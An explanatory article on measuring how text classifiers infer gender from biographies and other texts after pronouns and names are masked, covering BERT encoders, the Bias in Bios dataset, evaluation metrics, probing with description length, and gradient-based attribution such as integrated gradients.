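# Which words let a text classifier infer gender, and does masking them remove the signal?

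## How is a classifier's ability to infer gender from text measured?

Gender inference from text is the task of predicting a person's gender from something they wrote or something another person wrote about them. In English this is often easy, because pronouns, titles and most first names indicate gender. But classifiers can often recover gender from a biography, résumé, medical note or reference letter even after someone has removed all of those words. This matters to employers and universities that remove names and pronouns to hide an applicant's gender from the people or software that read the application next. Researchers have therefore tried to find and mask the remaining words that carry the signal. Their success is hard to judge, because a score such as "63% accurate" can mean quite different things depending on the texts and labels used.

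### From tokens to a prediction

Most of this research uses encoders. An encoder is a transformer model (a kind of neural network) that turns a whole text into vectors, or lists of numbers, one for each token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced the best-known encoder. Encoders remain a sensible tool for sorting texts into classes. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained encoders and text-generating models with the same recipe, at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and the encoders did better at classification.

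BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words are single tokens, and a rare surname may come out as several pieces. The model looks up a vector for each token, adds information about its position, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers (twelve in the smaller version, with 768 numbers per vector). Each layer mixes context into every vector by self-attention. For each token $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them vectors, and then takes a weighted sum of the values of all tokens in the text:

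$$a_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The better the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$, the more $j$'s value contributes to the new vector for $i$. Text-generating models block attention to later tokens, but in an encoder each token draws on the words on both sides, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. After twelve layers, the vector for "surgery" in a biography depends on the entire biography, including any "she" in it. This complicates the search for gendered words, because by the last layer the vectors of many tokens may contain information that came from a single one.

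BERT also puts a special token, written [CLS], in front of every text. It stands for no word. Its final vector, the [CLS] vector, commonly represents the whole text for classification. To build a gender classifier (a model that predicts the recorded gender of a text's subject or author), researchers add one layer of weights $W$ on top:

$$\hat{y}=\mathrm{softmax}(h_{\mathrm{CLS}}\,W)$$

The softmax turns two raw scores into two probabilities that add up to one, say 0.8 for "female" and 0.2 for "male". Training, here called fine-tuning, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on labelled texts. The loss for each text is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label. Devlin and colleagues adjusted all the encoder's parameters along with $W$, but Jurafsky and Martin note that changing only the last few layers is often enough. Fine-tuning matters especially for the [CLS]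 vector, which Devlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful summary of a text without it.

Before it sees any labelled biographies, the encoder is pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text. In BERT's main pretraining task, the training procedure picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a special mask token, and had the model predict the originals from the surrounding words. When the hidden token was "she" or "his", predicting it meant inferring gender. The encoder therefore already associates many ordinary words with gendered pronouns when training on the biographies begins.

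### Whose gender, and where the label comes from

In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) distinguish between the gender of the person a text is about, the person speaking, and the person addressed. They trained a classifier for each and tested all three on sentences that crowdworkers had rewritten to make one of these genders clear. The classifier for speakers averaged 78% on speakers but 47% on subjects. (It could also output "neutral", so a score below half is possible.) The classifier for subjects transferred better, averaging 70% on subjects and 68% on speakers, but 44% on addressees. A result about authors is therefore weak evidence about subjects. This matters in hiring and admissions, where the applicant is the author of a cover letter but the subject of a reference letter, whose author may be of a different gender.

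Gender labels may come from a form that an applicant filled in or from a field in a patient's medical record. Where nobody recorded the gender, researchers infer it, usually from the pronouns the text uses for its subject. Some labels are a classifier's output, such as those for the restaurant reviewers in one of the datasets that Dinan and colleagues used.

Inferred gender labels contain errors. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) includes a check on 9,600 model-written narratives in which the main character's gender was fixed in advance. A language model that inferred the gender from names, titles and pronouns was correct in 90.5% of them, gave the opposite gender in 5.5% and found none in 4.0%. Counting pronouns would have failed on the 15.9% of narratives that were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. If 5.5% of the labels in a test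 set are wrong, a classifier that is always right will have a measured accuracy of only 94.5%.

Nearly all the datasets have two labels, male and female, though Dinan and colleagues added "neutral" and "unknown". With only two labels, the scores below don't measure how well a classifier would do for non-binary people, who are either mislabeled or left out of the data.

### Words that state gender and words that merely correlate with it

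An explicit gender word states gender: a pronoun, a title such as "Mrs", a gendered noun such as "mother", a first name. An implicit cue is a word or pattern that does not state gender but turns up more often in texts about, or by, one gender. Dinan and colleagues looked for such words in Wikipedia biographies by computing

$$\frac{P(\text{word}\mid\text{gender})}{P(\text{word})}$$

for every verb, adjective and adverb with more than 500 occurrences. A ratio above 1 means that the word is over-represented for that gender. Among the top adverbs for women were "romantically" and "emotionally", and among the top verbs for men "presiding" and "oversee". Some cues exist only in combination. "Bag" is a neutral word until "old" precedes it, when it can become an insult for an elderly woman. No list of single words will catch that, and an encoder, which mixes context into every vector, can.

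Some words don't fit these definitions cleanly. "Husband" is an explicit gender word, but in a biography it specifies the gender of the subject's spouse and indicates the subject's own gender only statistically.

### Bias in Bios

Studies in this literature most often use the Bias in Bios dataset (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with what looks like a name, followed by "is a" and an occupation. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The median biography has 72 tokens. The original task was to predict a person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which names the occupation. Gender labels come from the pronouns. Since people usually write such biographies themselves,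 in the third person, De-Arteaga and colleagues regard the pronouns as likely self-identification, but they acknowledge that a binary label erases people who do not fit it.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that 53.7% of the biographies are about men. The full dataset is no longer public, and later work such as *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a copy with about 98% of it, so small differences between papers may come from the data.

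The scrubbed version deletes the subject's first name and eleven words: *he*, *she*, *her*, *his*, *him*, *hers*, *himself*, *herself*, *mr*, *mrs* and *ms*. (Masking instead replaces words with a mask token or a neutral filler.) In an invented example from De-Arteaga and colleagues, scrubbing a nurse's biography removes "She" and "Nancy" but leaves her university, graduation year and experience with weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes.

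Because the labels come from pronouns, an intact biography contains its own label, and near-perfect accuracy on intact texts shows little more than that the classifier found the pronouns. The list of deleted words is also short and omits "mother", "wife", "husband" and "woman", so a classifier that beats chance on scrubbed biographies may be relying partly on these explicit gender words.

A classifier can also do well by recognising occupations, for example by predicting that nurses are women when most nurses in the data are. To rule this out, De-Arteaga and colleagues kept only the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies for each gender and drew 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each, 42,000 texts in all. Occupation then doesn't help predict gender, and chance accuracy is exactly 50%.

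### Scores, and what to compare them with

Most datasets lack that balance, so the choice of metric can change the conclusion. All the usual metrics except the last one below are calculated from four counts. If "male" is the positive class, true positives (TP) are men labelled male, false negatives (FN) are men labelled female, true negatives (TN) are women labelled female, and false positives (FP) are women labelled male.

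- Accuracy is the share of correct labels, (TP + TN) divided by the number of texts.
- Balanced accuracy, which some papers call macro recall, is the average of two recalls: the share of men labelled male and the share of women labelled female.
- Macro-F1 starts from the F1 score of each class. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of texts given a label that deserve it. Macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores.
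- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between true and predicted labels. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen man gets a higher "male" probability than a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

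Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts, 690 about men and 310 about women, the same proportions as the recommendation letters studied in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026). A program that ignores the text and always outputs "male" is right 690 times. Its accuracy of 0.69 is the majority baseline, the score from always answering with the more common class. Its recall is 1 for men and 0 for women, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50. For men, precision is 0.69 and F1 is 2 × 0.69 / 1.69 = 0.817. For women, F1 is 0, so macro-F1 is 0.408. The MCC formula gives zero divided by zero, and *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) shows why 0 is the sensible value to use.

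Now take a classifier that labels 510 of the men and 124 of the women correctly. (The counts are made up for the illustration.)

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "male" | 0.690 | 0.500 | 0.408 | 0 |
| Coin toss (expected) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0 |
| Classifier with 510 men and 124 women right | 0.634 | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.140 |

The classifier's 63% accuracy is lower than that of the majority baseline, which ignores the text and labels everything male. The classifier has still picked up a weak signal. It labelled 696 texts male, and if it had assigned those 696 labels at random, it would have been right about 57% of the time. The balanced accuracy of 0.57 and the MCC of 0.14 reflect this signal, but comparing plain accuracy with the majority baseline hides it.

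The macro-F1 of a program that has no information about gender depends on how often it outputs each label. In this test set, always answering "male" scores 0.408 and a coin toss scores 0.481. The upper limit for such a program is 0.50, which it reaches by guessing "male" for a random 69% of the texts. A macro-F1 of 0.45 would therefore not be evidence of signal, even though it beats the majority baseline. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, adds that two different formulas are called macro-F1 and can differ by as much as 0.5, so a paper should say which one it uses.

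Specialists disagree about which single metric is best. Opitz finds that balanced accuracy has all five properties one might want in a metric, including that it does not change with the share of men in the test set. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer MCC, which is high only if the classifier finds most members of each class and most of its labels are correct. They concede that MCC depends on the class shares in the test set, which are often arbitrary. Balanced accuracy, preferably reported with the recall for each class, seems the better choice for measuring whether a text holds information about gender, because the share of men in the dataset is irrelevant to that question. MCC is more useful to someone who means to act on the predicted labels.

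AUROC can detect a signal that all the label-based metrics miss. Suppose a classifier gives every man a "male" probability of 0.8 and every woman 0.6. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it labels everybody male and scores exactly at the majority baseline, but its AUROC is 1 because the probabilities separate men from women perfectly. Classifiers trained on imbalanced data tend to favour the larger class, so a label-based score at the majority baseline does not prove that the signal is gone.

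The size of the test set matters too. With 1,000 texts, as in the example above, the standard error of the balanced accuracy is about 0.016, so 0.57 is well above chance. With 100 texts in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 0.05, and 0.57 could easily be luck.

### Testing the same classifier, or training a new one

Researchers can measure the effect of masking a list of suspect words in two ways, which can give opposite results.

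In a fixed-classifier test, researchers mask the words only in the test texts and run a classifier already trained on unmasked texts. The change in its output shows how much the masking affects that particular classifier. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar test on classifiers that predict occupation. They removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gender words for their counterparts ("he" for "she" and so on), without retraining the classifiers. The predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of the biographies, depending on the type of classifier, so the classifiers had evidently been using the gender words.

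In a retrained-classifier test, researchers mask the words in the training texts as well and train a new classifier on what is left. Its score shows whether the remaining text still holds information about gender, regardless of what the old classifier relied on. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran this test, but they deleted the words instead of masking them. Their new gender classifier, which used a recurrent neural network (an older design than BERT), reached 68.2% accuracy on the balanced subsample of scrubbed biographies, where chance is 50%.

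Testing an existing classifier on masked text can give a different result from training a new one on that text. Nearly all biographies contain a pronoun. When a gender classifier is trained on intact biographies, the pronouns alone bring its loss close to zero, so training does little to make it learn weaker cues. Masking the pronouns at test time may therefore make its accuracy collapse, even though the weaker cues remain. A new classifier trained on the masked biographies learns those cues and can still infer gender.

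If performance collapses in the fixed-classifier test, some of the drop may also come from the presence of mask tokens, not from the loss of the words they replace. BERT's pretraining text contains many mask tokens, but ordinary fine-tuning text contains none. Devlin and colleagues reduced this mismatch by replacing only 80% of the tokens chosen for prediction with mask tokens, while 10% became random tokens and 10% stayed the same. Still, a gender classifier fine-tuned on normal biographies has not learned to classify text that contains masks. The retrained classifier does not have this problem because it is trained on masked text throughout.

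The fixed-classifier test shows an auditor which words a deployed system uses. An employer who wants to know whether masked résumés could still reveal gender to some other system needs the retrained-classifier test, and should treat its result as a minimum. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) turned the same scrubbed biographies into vectors with nine different models. They then trained a gender classifier on each set of vectors, together with a few structured fields from the CV. The data were half male and half female, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. Accuracy ranged from 74.5% with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, to 80.2% with a large commercial model from OpenAI; BERT reached 77.4%. A researcher who had tried only fastText would have underestimated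 how much the text still revealed about gender, and even the best of the nine models may not have captured everything.

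## What does a probe show about gender inside an encoder?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's frozen vectors. If it can predict gender from the vectors, they contain information about gender. Researchers use probes to examine where in a model this information sits, and whether an encoder trained for another task, such as sorting biographies by occupation, holds it too. A gender classifier's accuracy doesn't show either of these, because it measures what the whole model can do after training on gender labels. Probes also have limits. Part of the score may come from what the probe itself learned in training, and even a sound score doesn't show which word the information came from or whether the model uses it.

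### How to train a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a method that uses two separately trained models, the one under study and the probe. Applied to gender in biographies, the method has four steps.

1. Freeze the encoder, so that training the probe cannot change its weights.
2. Run each biography through the encoder and save a vector $h$ from a chosen layer and token position. The usual choice is the [CLS] vector of the last layer, but any layer and any token will do, as will an average over all tokens.
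3. Train the probe on the saved vectors of some of the biographies, with recorded gender as the label. The simplest probe is linear, $\hat{z}=\mathrm{softmax}(hA+b)$. With 768 numbers per vector and two genders, it has 1,538 adjustable weights, against more than 100 million in the encoder.
4. Let the probe predict the gender for held-out biographies, and compare its score with chance.

A linear probe has the same form as the output layer of a gender classifier, but the encoder stays frozen, so the probe can use only the information already in the vectors.

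The choice of vector in step 2 can decide the result. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) probed a version of Llama 3.1, a text-generating model, that they had trained to summarise hospital notes. Only the last token in such a model can draw on the whole text, so its vector is a natural substitute for the [CLS] vector. A linear probe on that vector predicted the patient's recorded gender with 76.9% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was 99.7% on the average of all the tokens' vectors from the same layer and notes, which is unsurprising because de-identified notes generally still contain pronouns. Someone who had probed only the last token would have concluded that the model retained gender rather weakly. The pattern was the same for recorded race, which had five equally common categories and chance at 20%. Linear probes reached about 23% on the last token's vector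 and about 32% on the average.

Liu and colleagues then trained the model to make gender harder to read from the last token's vector. The probe's accuracy on that vector fell to 70.0%, but its accuracy on the average token vector was still 99.5%. A low probe score on one vector is therefore weak evidence that gender is hard to read from the rest of the model.

### When the probe does the work

A high score can mislead too. A probe learns from labelled examples, and one with enough capacity may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the encoder has worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in ELMo, an encoder older than BERT. They built a nonsense version of the task, a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs.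 The encoder has no reason to represent these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it did almost as well on meaningless tags as on real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Selectivity remains a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents it as the answer to this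 problem.

Control tasks are awkward to apply to gender, however. They work for words because the same words appear in the training and test texts, so a probe can do well by memorising them. A biography normally appears only once, so if researchers gave each one a random gender, no probe could beat 50% on held-out texts, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus 50 points. Belinkov notes more generally that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences.

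One solution is to identify a shortcut the probe might be taking and design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for vectors taken from successive positions in a chain of reasoning. A probe could do well on these just by recognising the position, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the true labels among vectors from the same position. For biographies the obvious shortcut is occupation, and the equivalent control would shuffle the gender labels within each occupation. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that most nurses in the data are women, but nothing else about gender. If the real probe scores higher, the difference must come from something other than occupation.

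Another objection to control tasks is that the control score reflects the vectors as well as the probe, whereas the tasks assume that only the probe can be responsible for it. Random tags depend on which word is present, and some vectors make the word easier to identify than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that reads out parts of speech by prompting a language model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the paper had suggested that it contributes little of its own. Hewitt and Liang's own data also support the objection. Their linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), and they suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

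### Counting bits instead of correct answers

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that also reflects how hard it is for a probe to extract the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors of $n$ biographies, but only Alice has the gender labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the vectors contained no information about gender, each label would take one bit. If both have the same trained probe, a label to which it assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 0.15 bits if the probe assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 bits if it assigns 0.1.

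Bob has no trained probe at the start, and sending him one would cost bits too. The online code gets around this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block at full price. Both of them train the same probe on it and use that probe to encode the second block, then retrain on both blocks to encode the third, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at examples $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, the total length is

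$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $x$ stands for the vectors, $y$ for the labels and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Compression is the full price divided by this length, $n\log_2 K / L_{\text{online}}$. A value of 1 means that the vectors saved nothing.

If 1,000 biographies are split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600, the first block takes 100 bits. If the probe then averages 0.6 bits per label on the second block and 0.3 on the third, the total is 100 + 180 + 180 = 460 bits, and compression is 2.2. With another encoder's vectors, the probe might need more examples to learn gender and average 0.9 and 0.6 bits on those blocks. The total would then be 730 bits and compression 1.4, even if the two probes were equally accurate after seeing all 1,000 biographies. The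 online code therefore gives higher compression when a probe can learn gender from fewer examples.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison using description length. On ELMo's lowest layer, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which makes no sense as a measure of what the encoder represents. Sending the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases, while description length never did. Later work has applied description length to demographic attributes, for instance *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021).

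### Gender in RoBERTa's vectors

The most informative application of probing to gender is by Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder of the same type as BERT, to predict occupation from the Bias in Bios biographies, then froze it and trained a linear probe to predict gender from the [CLS] vector. They also probed RoBERTa before fine-tuning and a copy with random weights. An uncompressed gender label takes one bit, so dividing 1 by the compression gives the approximate number of bits per label.

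| Encoder | Compression | Bits per label (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, not fine-tuned | 10.12 | 0.10 |
| Random weights | 5.61 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned for occupation on original biographies | 4.12 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned for occupation on scrubbed biographies | 1.70 | 0.59 |

The second row is surprising because an encoder with random weights has learned nothing, yet its vectors reduce the number of bits needed to encode the labels by about 82%. Pretraining raises that reduction only to about 90%. The likely explanation is that a random encoder still assigns "she" and "he" different arbitrary but fixed vectors, which its attention layers blend into the [CLS] vector. Biographies with "she" therefore differ consistently from those with "he", and the probe learns from its labelled examples which is which.

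A compression of 4 or 5 on texts with pronouns is therefore no evidence that an encoder has learned to represent gender. Only the difference between 10.12 and 5.61 can be credited to pretraining. The random baseline matters much less for disclosure risk. If a company stores [CLS] vectors of job applications, an outsider with a probe can recover the applicants' gender even if the encoder never learned to represent it.

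Fine-tuning for occupation brought compression below the random baseline, though the result varied a good deal between training runs (the standard deviation over ten runs was 1.24). The fine-tuned encoder's vectors still save about three quarters of the bits, so a result below the baseline doesn't mean that the encoder holds no gender information beyond chance. Fine-tuning probably reorganised the [CLS] vector around occupation, which made gender harder to read without removing it.

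The drop to 1.70 after scrubbing is large and consistent between runs, but its meaning depends on whether the biographies used to probe this encoder were also scrubbed, which Orgad and colleagues leave unclear. If they were, much of the drop reflects the missing pronouns. If not, the encoder had stopped passing on pronouns that were in its input, which would be a more interesting result. Their accuracy figures suggest that the texts were scrubbed, since the probe identified the recorded gender in 90.7% of cases on the original biographies and 68.8% on the scrubbed data. In that case, 1.70 should be compared with the result for a random encoder run on scrubbed biographies instead of with 5.61, but they do not report that result.

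The 68.8% is well above chance, which is 50% because Orgad and colleagues also balanced the genders within each occupation. It is very close to the 68.2% that De-Arteaga and colleagues got from a recurrent network trained directly on scrubbed text. Both figures are minimum estimates. Nearly every original biography contains a pronoun, yet a linear probe on one vector scores only 90.7% on those texts, so it misses some of the gender information in them. It probably misses some in scrubbed biographies too, since Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys reached up to 80.2% with other models' vectors and a few structured CV fields.

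### Why a probe doesn't find the word

Probing the vector of every token in a biography doesn't reliably identify the gendered words, because self-attention spreads information between tokens. A high probe score at a token shows only that gender information has reached that position. In "She is a surgeon in Leeds", a probe on the last-layer vector at "surgeon" may well predict that the person is a woman, though the word itself, if anything, suggests a man. A probe at "Leeds" or even at the full stop may well make the same prediction.

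Comparing layers gives a first hint about where gender information comes from. Before the first attention layer, the vector at "surgeon" depends only on the word and its position. If a probe can't recover gender from that vector but can recover it several layers up, the information must have come from other tokens, though not necessarily from "she".

Researchers can test that by masking the pronoun, running the sentence through the encoder again and probing the new vector at "surgeon". If the score falls to chance, the pronoun was the source. If it barely falls, the probe did not need the pronoun, and the gender information can come from "surgeon" itself or from elsewhere in the text. As with gender classifiers, it is safer to train a new probe on the masked sentences than to reuse the old one, and to balance the genders within each occupation so that the probe cannot beat chance just by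 recognising the occupation.

Orgad and colleagues probed sentences that mention people by occupation and refer to one of them with a pronoun. They masked the pronouns and trained a probe to predict, from the occupation word's vector, the gender stereotypically associated with that occupation. They added occupations to the training data gradually, so the probe had to predict labels for occupations it had not yet seen. For pretrained RoBERTa, compression was 0.96, slightly worse than sending the labels without compression. With random weights it was 0.83. After fine-tuning for coreference resolution (the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to), it was 1.98, so the probe could now extract the stereotype from the occupation word's vector even with the pronoun masked. Because the labels are stereotypes and not anyone's recorded gender, the experiment shows what an occupation word and its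 remaining context can contribute to a vector, not how a gender classifier treats real biographies.

### Present is not the same as used

Even when it is clear where the information found by a probe comes from, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the models only on past-tense sentence pairs, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in these models' vectors with up to about 83% accuracy, nearly the same as for models trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense text. Most of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to just over 60%, still above chance.

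They then removed any possible link between the property and the task. The models had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less well when the model's vectors were small. Networks with spare capacity seem to keep information that the task doesn't require. These were older designs, not transformers, but BERT-type encoders have more capacity and far more pretraining, so they probably keep such information too.

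Orgad and colleagues found that fine-tuning an occupation classifier on a subset of the data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation greatly reduced some of the gaps between how it treated men and women. The predictions depended less on gender, but a probe could still read gender from the encoder about as easily as before (compression was 3.57 instead of 4.12).

A gender classifier uses the gender information in its [CLS] vector, but it is uncertain which cues that information came from. A probe might show that an encoder's vectors record whether someone attended a women's college, but if the biography also contains "she", the classifier may not use the college to infer gender.

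Ravichander and colleagues argue that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one, because if a property cannot be read from a model's vectors, the model is probably not relying on it. Given what Liu and colleagues found, this holds only for the vector tested, and only if the probe was good enough. Positive results can also be informative. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which the easier a property was to extract, as measured by description length, the more likely models were to base their predictions on it. But this is a correlation, and Belinkov's review also describes cases where removing an easily read property from the vectors (the idea behind amnesic probing and concept erasure) did little harm to the model's performance. To establish that a model uses a property, researchers have to change the text or the vectors and see whether the prediction changes.

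## How do gradients assign credit to individual tokens?

To find the words behind a particular prediction, researchers usually use attribution methods, which score each token by how much it contributed. Many of these methods use gradients, because one backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every token at once. Gradient-based methods differ in how they turn gradients into scores, and seemingly minor settings can change which words score highest.

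### Gradient norm and gradient times input

A gender classifier's output layer computes a raw score, or logit, for each gender. Let $s$ be the "female" logit minus the "male" logit, so that a positive $s$ means the classifier predicts "female". Each token $i$ enters the model as an embedding $x_i$, the vector that the model looks up for it. The gradient of $s$ with respect to this embedding is a list of 768 slopes:

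$$g_i=\nabla_{x_i}s=\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{i,1}},\dots,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{i,768}}\right)$$

Each slope is the rate at which $s$ would rise if that number in the embedding increased slightly. The gradient norm reduces the list to one score, its length as a vector:

$$\lVert g_i\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_k g_{i,k}^2}$$

A large gradient norm for a token means that small changes to its embedding would change the gender score a lot. The norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the token moves the score toward male or female, and "she" and "he" may both have large norms.

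Gradient times input is the dot product $g_i\cdot x_i$, which can be positive or negative. In a linear model, where $s=b+\sum_i w_i\cdot x_i$, the gradient is $w_i$ and the product is exactly the token's contribution to the score. These contributions add up to $s-b$.

Gradients generally don't assign credit to individual tokens in a transformer. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to two components, attention and LayerNorm. The attention weights themselves depend on the tokens. LayerNorm subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Multiplying its input by a constant leaves its output almost unchanged, so the gradient-times-input scores of its inputs add up to nearly zero, regardless of the scores at its output.

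Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial cue words in the training texts of BERT classifiers. The gradient norm nearly always ranked the cues at the top, while gradient times input and the plain average of the slopes often failed to. LayerNorm may explain the difference. BERT applies it to the embeddings before the first attention layer, which cancels any change that only rescales an embedding or adds the same amount to all its numbers. Gradient times input measures the effect of the first kind of change, and the average slope measures the effect of the second.

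### Saturation and integrated gradients

All of these scores depend on the slope at the unmodified text, which can be zero even when a word matters. For example, a toy classifier could score a biography as $f(x)=\min(x,1)$, where $x$ counts its feminine words. With two such words, the score is 1 and the slope is 0, because a slightly higher or lower count would not change the score. Gradient norm and gradient times input therefore give the words no credit, even though removing both would lower the score to 0. Something similar can happen in a real classifier once "she" and "her" have made the prediction almost certain.

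Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{x_i}\,s\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

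In the toy example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. That equals $f(2)-f(0)$, as it must, because integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i=s(x)-s(x')$$

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the tokens. If the two feminine words are separate inputs and the score is $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$, each word gets ½. Suppose instead that a cue works only when two words occur together, as in "old bag", and the score is $\min(x_1,x_2)$. For $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, the input that limits the score. The Shapley value, on which the SHAP method builds, would give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

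Software approximates the integral by averaging the slope at evenly spaced points. With 5 points in the toy example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), two lie where the slope is 1, and the attribution is 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5%, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference in scores. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) uses 300 points for a RoBERTa model that rates how goal-directed a text is, because the error levelled off there.

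### Settings that change the ranking

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report those assumptions along with the scores. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The most debated setting in integrated gradients is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding for text, because training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token, because it replaces words of every kind during pretraining. The padding token (the filler that brings texts to equal length) has an untrained embedding, which could happen to lie close to some word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language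 Models* (2026) also uses the mask token, for a model trained to fill in masks.

Experiments conflict on which baseline works best. When Bastings and colleagues differentiated logits, the mask baseline mostly beat the zero baseline on BERT. Aghababaei and colleagues compared zero, mask, padding and mean-embedding baselines on their RoBERTa model and found small differences, but the mask was consistently the worst. Since neither the mask nor the zero baseline is always better, it seems sensible to run both and to be wary of words that rank high with only one.

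*Sequential Integrated Gradients* also changes the path. It scores each word by moving only that word from the mask to its real embedding, leaving the rest of the text intact. This keeps the intermediate texts closer to real ones, but completeness no longer holds. Aghababaei and colleagues found that it took about ten times as long as the ordinary method and helped only on texts of up to about ten tokens.

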